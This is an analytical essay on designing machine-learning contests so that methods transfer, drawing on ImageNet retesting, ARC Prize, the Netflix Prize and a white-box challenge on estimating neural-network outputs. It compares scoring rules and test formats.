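Researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs for years, which gave them many chances to overfit. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one.

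The gains carried over in full, so there was little sign of adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. The drop in scores disappeared when they chose the photographs that human labellers had most consistently matched to their categories. A ranking can therefore hold on new cases even when the scores change.

A hidden test set offers less protection against overfitting when a model has already seen many similar problems. Each ARC Prize puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that a model can still overfit if the public and private puzzles are very alike and it has trained on a lot of public material about them. When the organisers tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC Prize or colours. In its reasoning, the model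 still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the puzzles use for those numbers.

This is good evidence that the model had trained on such puzzles, but weaker evidence that the training raised its score. The organisers say they cannot measure the effect or tell whether it was deliberate. Testing on more hidden puzzles in the same format would not resolve this, because knowing the format helps with all of them.

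Entrants in the white-box challenge often found that an improvement disappeared on new networks. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, andrei_bulzan gained 8.24% during development by adapting the set of inputs to each network's weights, but the gain did not carry over. Team Puffi found that a well-chosen subset of its inputs could be much more accurate than the full set. But the team needed the correct answers to choose that subset, and every rule it tried without them failed on other networks.

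### Other sizes and datasets

A method can pass every test on new cases and still fail when the problem changes size. skye_nygaard's Phase 1 entry returns zeros unless the network is 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The write-up describes it as a specialised entry, "not a general tool".

Even without the check, the entry would not work in Phase 2. For inputs with n dimensions, its geometric design needs n² + 2n directions. At width 256 that is 66,048, which just fits the budget. At width 1,024 it is 1,050,624, but the budget allows only about 65,500 runs. An entrant could use about a sixteenth of the larger design, but the method depends on nearly all of it. When skye_nygaard kept only a quarter of the directions at width 256, the raw error rose sixfold and the score became 1.56 times worse.

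504aldo's mechanistic entry is also built for one shape, but parts of it look easier to generalise. When it compresses old statistics, it keeps 384 and 224 directions, which are 3/8 and 7/32 of the width. 504aldo presents these fractions as a measured law, although the measurements come from a single width. The program also adjusts its fourth-order shortcut to each network, using a ratio it calculates as it runs.

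A contest that tests only one width and depth gives entrants little reason to find rules that set a method's constants automatically. Making the shortcut adaptive improved 504aldo's score by 1.3%, while the next change, one level of Strassen's faster matrix multiplication, improved it by 5.5%. If the test had included several widths and depths, a rule that set the constants automatically could have improved the score far more than the faster arithmetic.

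Two methods from the 2025 ARC Prize papers scored much lower when the benchmark kept its format but its puzzles got harder. The winning paper's 7-million-parameter network solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version and 8% in the second. A network from the third-placed paper, which trains on one puzzle at a time, fell from at least 20% to 4%. These drops show that a score on one version is a poor guide to the score on the next, but they don't prove that the methods had overfitted, because the organisers made the second version harder on purpose.

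### What Netflix used from its prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9525.

*Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* (2012), by Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico of Netflix, describes what the company did with the results. After a year, one team won an interim prize with an improvement of 8.43%. It had spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms. Netflix put the two best of these algorithms into its product, where they were still running in 2012.

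One of the two, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. It had an error of 0.8914. The other, a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, had an error of 0.8990. A simple blend of the two reached 0.88, an improvement of about 7.6% over Cinematch. The remaining 105 algorithms therefore contributed only about a tenth of the team's improvement.

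Even these two algorithms needed more work. The entrants had designed them for the contest's 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion. The algorithms also could not adapt as customers added new ratings.

The team that won the $1 million in 2009 blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Its needs had also changed, because many customers now streamed films instead of ordering DVDs by post, and predicting ratings had become only one part of recommending something to watch.

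The contest was still useful to Netflix, which got two working algorithms from the interim prize. But the scoring rule did not penalize complexity, so a team benefited from adding a hundred models even if they improved its score by only a fraction of a percentage point. Netflix had to decide which parts were worth keeping, which it could do because the interim winners had handed over their code.

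### Random or trained networks

Participants in the white-box challenge asked the organisers to use trained networks instead of random ones. The organisers agreed that trained networks were the real goal, as AIcrowd's challenge page also says, but gave two reasons for starting with random ones.

The organisers' practical reason was that entrants could defeat the purpose of a contest on trained networks by fitting predictors offline. Entrants who know how the organisers train the networks can train many of their own, measure the outputs, and fit a program that predicts the output from the weights. The organisers thought such a program would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat.

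Entrants can also fit their methods offline to random networks, which takes less compute than fitting to trained networks because they do not have to train the networks first. Pepper's entry, which used neural networks fitted to 499,000 random MLPs, had an error 4.8 times lower than the analytic method it was built on, but it still scored three times worse than plain sampling. Offline fitting therefore did not undermine the contest on random networks, at least in this attempt.

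Trained networks are probably more vulnerable, because networks trained on the same task end up behaving alike. Suppose entrants must estimate each network's accuracy, and the accuracies average 95.3% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A program that ignores the weights and always answers 95.3% has an average squared error of 10⁻⁶. A sampler needs about 45,000 runs per network to match that error. If the standard deviation is 1 point, about 450 runs are enough to match the program.

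The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, suggests adding enough random noise to a network's weights to change its accuracy substantially, and averaging a method's squared error over many noisy copies. A method that gives the same answer for every copy then does badly. Averaging over networks trained from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute. Entrants could still fit a predictor to noisy copies, so the organisers would also need to keep some of the training tasks secret.

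The organisers' other reason was that random networks are a necessary first step. They expect a trained network to contain all the complexity of a random one, plus additional structure. In their view, interpretability researchers often explain part of a network and then have to dismiss the rest as messy. Researchers who could already handle the mess could concentrate on the structure that training adds. The organisers also said that if random networks turned out intractable, they would rather find out early and abandon the project.

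AlgZoo gives some support to this view. The Alignment Research Center studied three networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list and tried to estimate their accuracy from their weights.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights, compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About one error in 13,000 | Far more efficient |
| 32 | 98.5% | About equally efficient |
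| 432 | 95.3% | No competitive method |

The smallest network divides its possible inputs into a few regions and applies a simple formula in each, so the researchers checked the regions one by one. This does not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number seen up to two steps earlier. The researchers used this idea to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining 11 neurons had dense connections that were hard to analyze this way, and the researchers could not turn what they knew into a good estimate.

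Those 11 neurons are the sort of mess the organisers had in mind. However, the researchers analysed the two smaller networks without any theory of random networks, so such a theory is not always necessary. It might not help with the third network either, because at the 1/n³ rate for third-order cumulant propagation, the squared error would be about 260,000 times larger at 16 neurons than at 1,024.

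Training may also remove the cancellation that makes cumulant propagation accurate. In a random network, the third-order terms in a neuron's input mostly cancel because their signs are random. If training gave them all the same sign, their sum would be about √n times larger, or 32 times at width 1,024. Training would rarely align every sign, but even partial alignment could make the statistics a method leaves out too large to ignore.

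Random networks are therefore more useful for ruling methods out than for showing that they will work on trained networks. A method that cannot handle a random network will probably fail on a trained one that contains similar mess, but a method that succeeds may work only because the weights are independent. *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo's paper on Team Puffi's mechanistic entry, lists trained weights and other widths among the open questions. The organisers' argument is a good reason for beginning with random networks, but not for leaving trained ones out of every round.

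### Averaging over two network shapes

Organisers who test entries on several sizes must also combine the results, and the formula they choose can determine who wins. This table compares two families of methods on the shapes used in Phase 1 (256 × 32) and Phase 2 (1,024 × 16).

| | Sampling | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 score | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Phase 2 score | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ |
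| Arithmetic mean | **6.8 × 10⁻⁷** | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Geometric mean | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | **9.4 × 10⁻⁸** |

Sampling has the higher arithmetic mean, but the mechanistic family's geometric mean (for two scores, the square root of their product) is more than four times sampling's.

The example is only an illustration, because the entries come from different teams and other choices would change the result. The sampling column combines skye_nygaard's designed inputs in Phase 1 with plain sampling in Phase 2, and the mechanistic column combines Team Puffi's entry with 504aldo's. The best methods based on means and covariances scored about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1, and using that figure would put the mechanistic column ahead on both averages. If designed inputs had beaten plain sampling by a factor of 4.2 in Phase 2, as they did in Phase 1, sampling would have led comfortably on the arithmetic mean but still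 lost on the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the larger of the two scores. Reducing 504aldo's 5.40 × 10⁻⁹ to zero would lower the mechanistic average by only 0.3%. An organiser who wants a method with no bad failures might accept this, but the mean gives entrants little reason to improve on a shape they already handle well.

The arithmetic mean also depends on the scale of the networks' outputs. If the organisers had doubled the last-layer weights of every Phase 2 network, their outputs would have doubled and the squared errors would have quadrupled. The arithmetic means would then have been 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for sampling and 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the mechanistic family, changing the winner even though neither method's error had changed relative to the outputs. This rescaling doubles both geometric means, so it leaves their ranking unchanged.

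The geometric mean also reduces the penalty for a single failure. If an entry has an error of 10⁻⁷ on 99 networks and returns zeros on one more, where its error is about 0.8, the failure makes the arithmetic mean 80,000 times worse but the geometric mean only about 17% worse. This would remove most of the need for large safety margins, although 17% is still enough to lose a close contest.

The geometric mean can give too much weight to very small errors. If an entry stored the answer to one network in 100 and cut its error there from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹², its geometric mean would improve by 11%. Organisers can limit this by treating every error below the noise in the reference values as equal to that noise, since differences between such errors don't show which method is better. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, two teams worked out that the reference values came from about a billion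 random inputs per network, but they estimated the remaining noise differently, at 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

### Comparing the designs

Organisers can encourage transfer in several ways, and each has its own cost and its own loophole.

| Design | What it rewards | Main cost | How entrants could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sizes, some hidden | Rules that work across widths and depths | Longer grading | Bundle a specialised program for each likely size |
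| Growth of error with depth | Errors that build up slowly | Very little | Be inaccurate on shallow networks |
| Accuracy–cost frontier | The best accuracy at each budget | No single winner | Submit many variants of one method |
| Separate tracks | The best method of each kind | Divided prize money and more policing | Disguise one kind of method as another |
| Final on trained networks | Progress towards the safety goal | New models and reference values | Fit a predictor to what the models have in common |
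| Rule changes between rounds | Teams that can adapt | Rewritten software and wasted work | Hold back ideas until the last round |

Hiding the exact network sizes would most directly affect programs like skye_nygaard's. If the organisers announced only a range, such as widths from 200 to 1,200 and depths from 6 to 40, entrants could not prepare separate constants for every combination. They would have to find a rule that gives reasonable constants for all of them, which is what a later user would need.

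Computing the reference values would not take very much time. A billion runs of a 1,024 × 16 network take about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, so a graphics processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could produce references for 500 such networks in about two days. Running the entries would take longer. With Phase 2's limit of 120 seconds per network, 100 entries on 500 networks could take up to 69 days of machine time, although many machines could share the work.

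The budget for each size is harder to choose. The white-box challenge's rule suits samplers equally well at every size, but under it the full third-order method would need 1.9 times the budget at 512 × 16 and 7.4 times the budget at 1,024 × 32. Even if the organisers chose the sizes at random, their choice of budgets would therefore favour one family of methods or the other.

Organisers would need almost no extra work to measure how quickly errors grow with depth, because entrants already return estimates for every layer. In Cipo's fits, the error of the organisers' fourth-order method grew as depth to the power 4.13, compared with 2.69 for their third-order method and 2.21 for Team Puffi's.

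This exponent would be a misleading score. The fourth-order method had the worst exponent of the three, but at 32 layers its error was less than half that of the third-order method. Its exponent was high because its error started much lower. Based on the fitted slopes, it was about 17 times more accurate than the third-order method at 8 layers. Cipo divides each error by the variance of a single run, and by that measure a plain sampler's error does not grow at all. A program that returned zeros would have nearly the same raw error at every depth. A geometric mean of the errors at several depths would be safer, because it rewards slow growth without rewarding a high initial error.

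**Frontiers.** A frontier is useful to people whose budgets differ from the contest's, since they can look up the best method for their own budget. On such a chart, Netflix's blend of two algorithms would have stood out next to the combination of 107. Organisers could stop entrants from filling the chart with variants by requiring a single program and running it at several budgets, such as 1%, 10% and 100% of the full amount. The grader already passes each program its budget. skye_nygaard's program doesn't use that number and always does the same calculation, so it would fail at the smaller budgets.

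If sampling and mechanistic methods had separate tracks, Team Puffi's new method would not have had to compete with samplers. But it would be hard to sort entries automatically. For example, skye_nygaard's sampler never builds its list of inputs for the first layer. It multiplies the weight matrix by a table of signs and applies a fast transform. This looks like algebra on the weights, but it gives the same result as running 66,048 inputs through the layer. Someone would have to read the code, as the judges of the smaller prize already do.

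If the organisers held a final on trained networks today and ranked entries by error, samplers would probably win. The Alignment Research Center says in AlgZoo that matching random sampling on most of the larger models, including the 432-parameter one, would be a major research breakthrough. A prize for matching random sampling would therefore make more sense than a prize by rank. ARC Prize has used a fixed threshold of 85% for its grand prize. Four teams passed it in 2026, Faisal reports, and the prize went to Yi-Chia Chen, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

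The organisers would also have to decide what information to give entrants. The research plan that Winer describes relies on a record of the structure that training adds. A final that supplied only the finished weights would therefore set a harder problem than the one the Alignment Research Center hopes to solve. Organisers could instead publish copies of each network saved at intervals during training, starting with the random network before training. Entrants could then begin with a method for random networks and try to correct it step by step.

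Organizers changed the problem in both the white-box challenge and ARC Prize after seeing how entrants solved it. In 2026, ARC Prize added a format in which a program has to explore an interactive environment without being told the rules or the goal. Faisal reports that Chen and Tufa Labs took the top two places in both formats. Chen won on the older puzzles, and Tufa Labs won the interactive contest with 72.56%.

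Results like these show that good teams can adapt, but not whether their original methods transfer, because teams can write a new program for each format. The same is true of the white-box challenge, where AIcrowd's new rules forced some entrants to rewrite their programs for Phase 2. Most of the changes that made mechanistic methods competitive came after entrants knew the new shape.

The organisers could test the methods by running the Phase 1 finalists unchanged on Phase 2's networks, with the old software and a larger budget. Programs written for one network shape, like skye_nygaard's, would return zeros or crash. The starter kit's covariance propagation has already passed this kind of test, since it ran unchanged in both rounds and scored better in the second.
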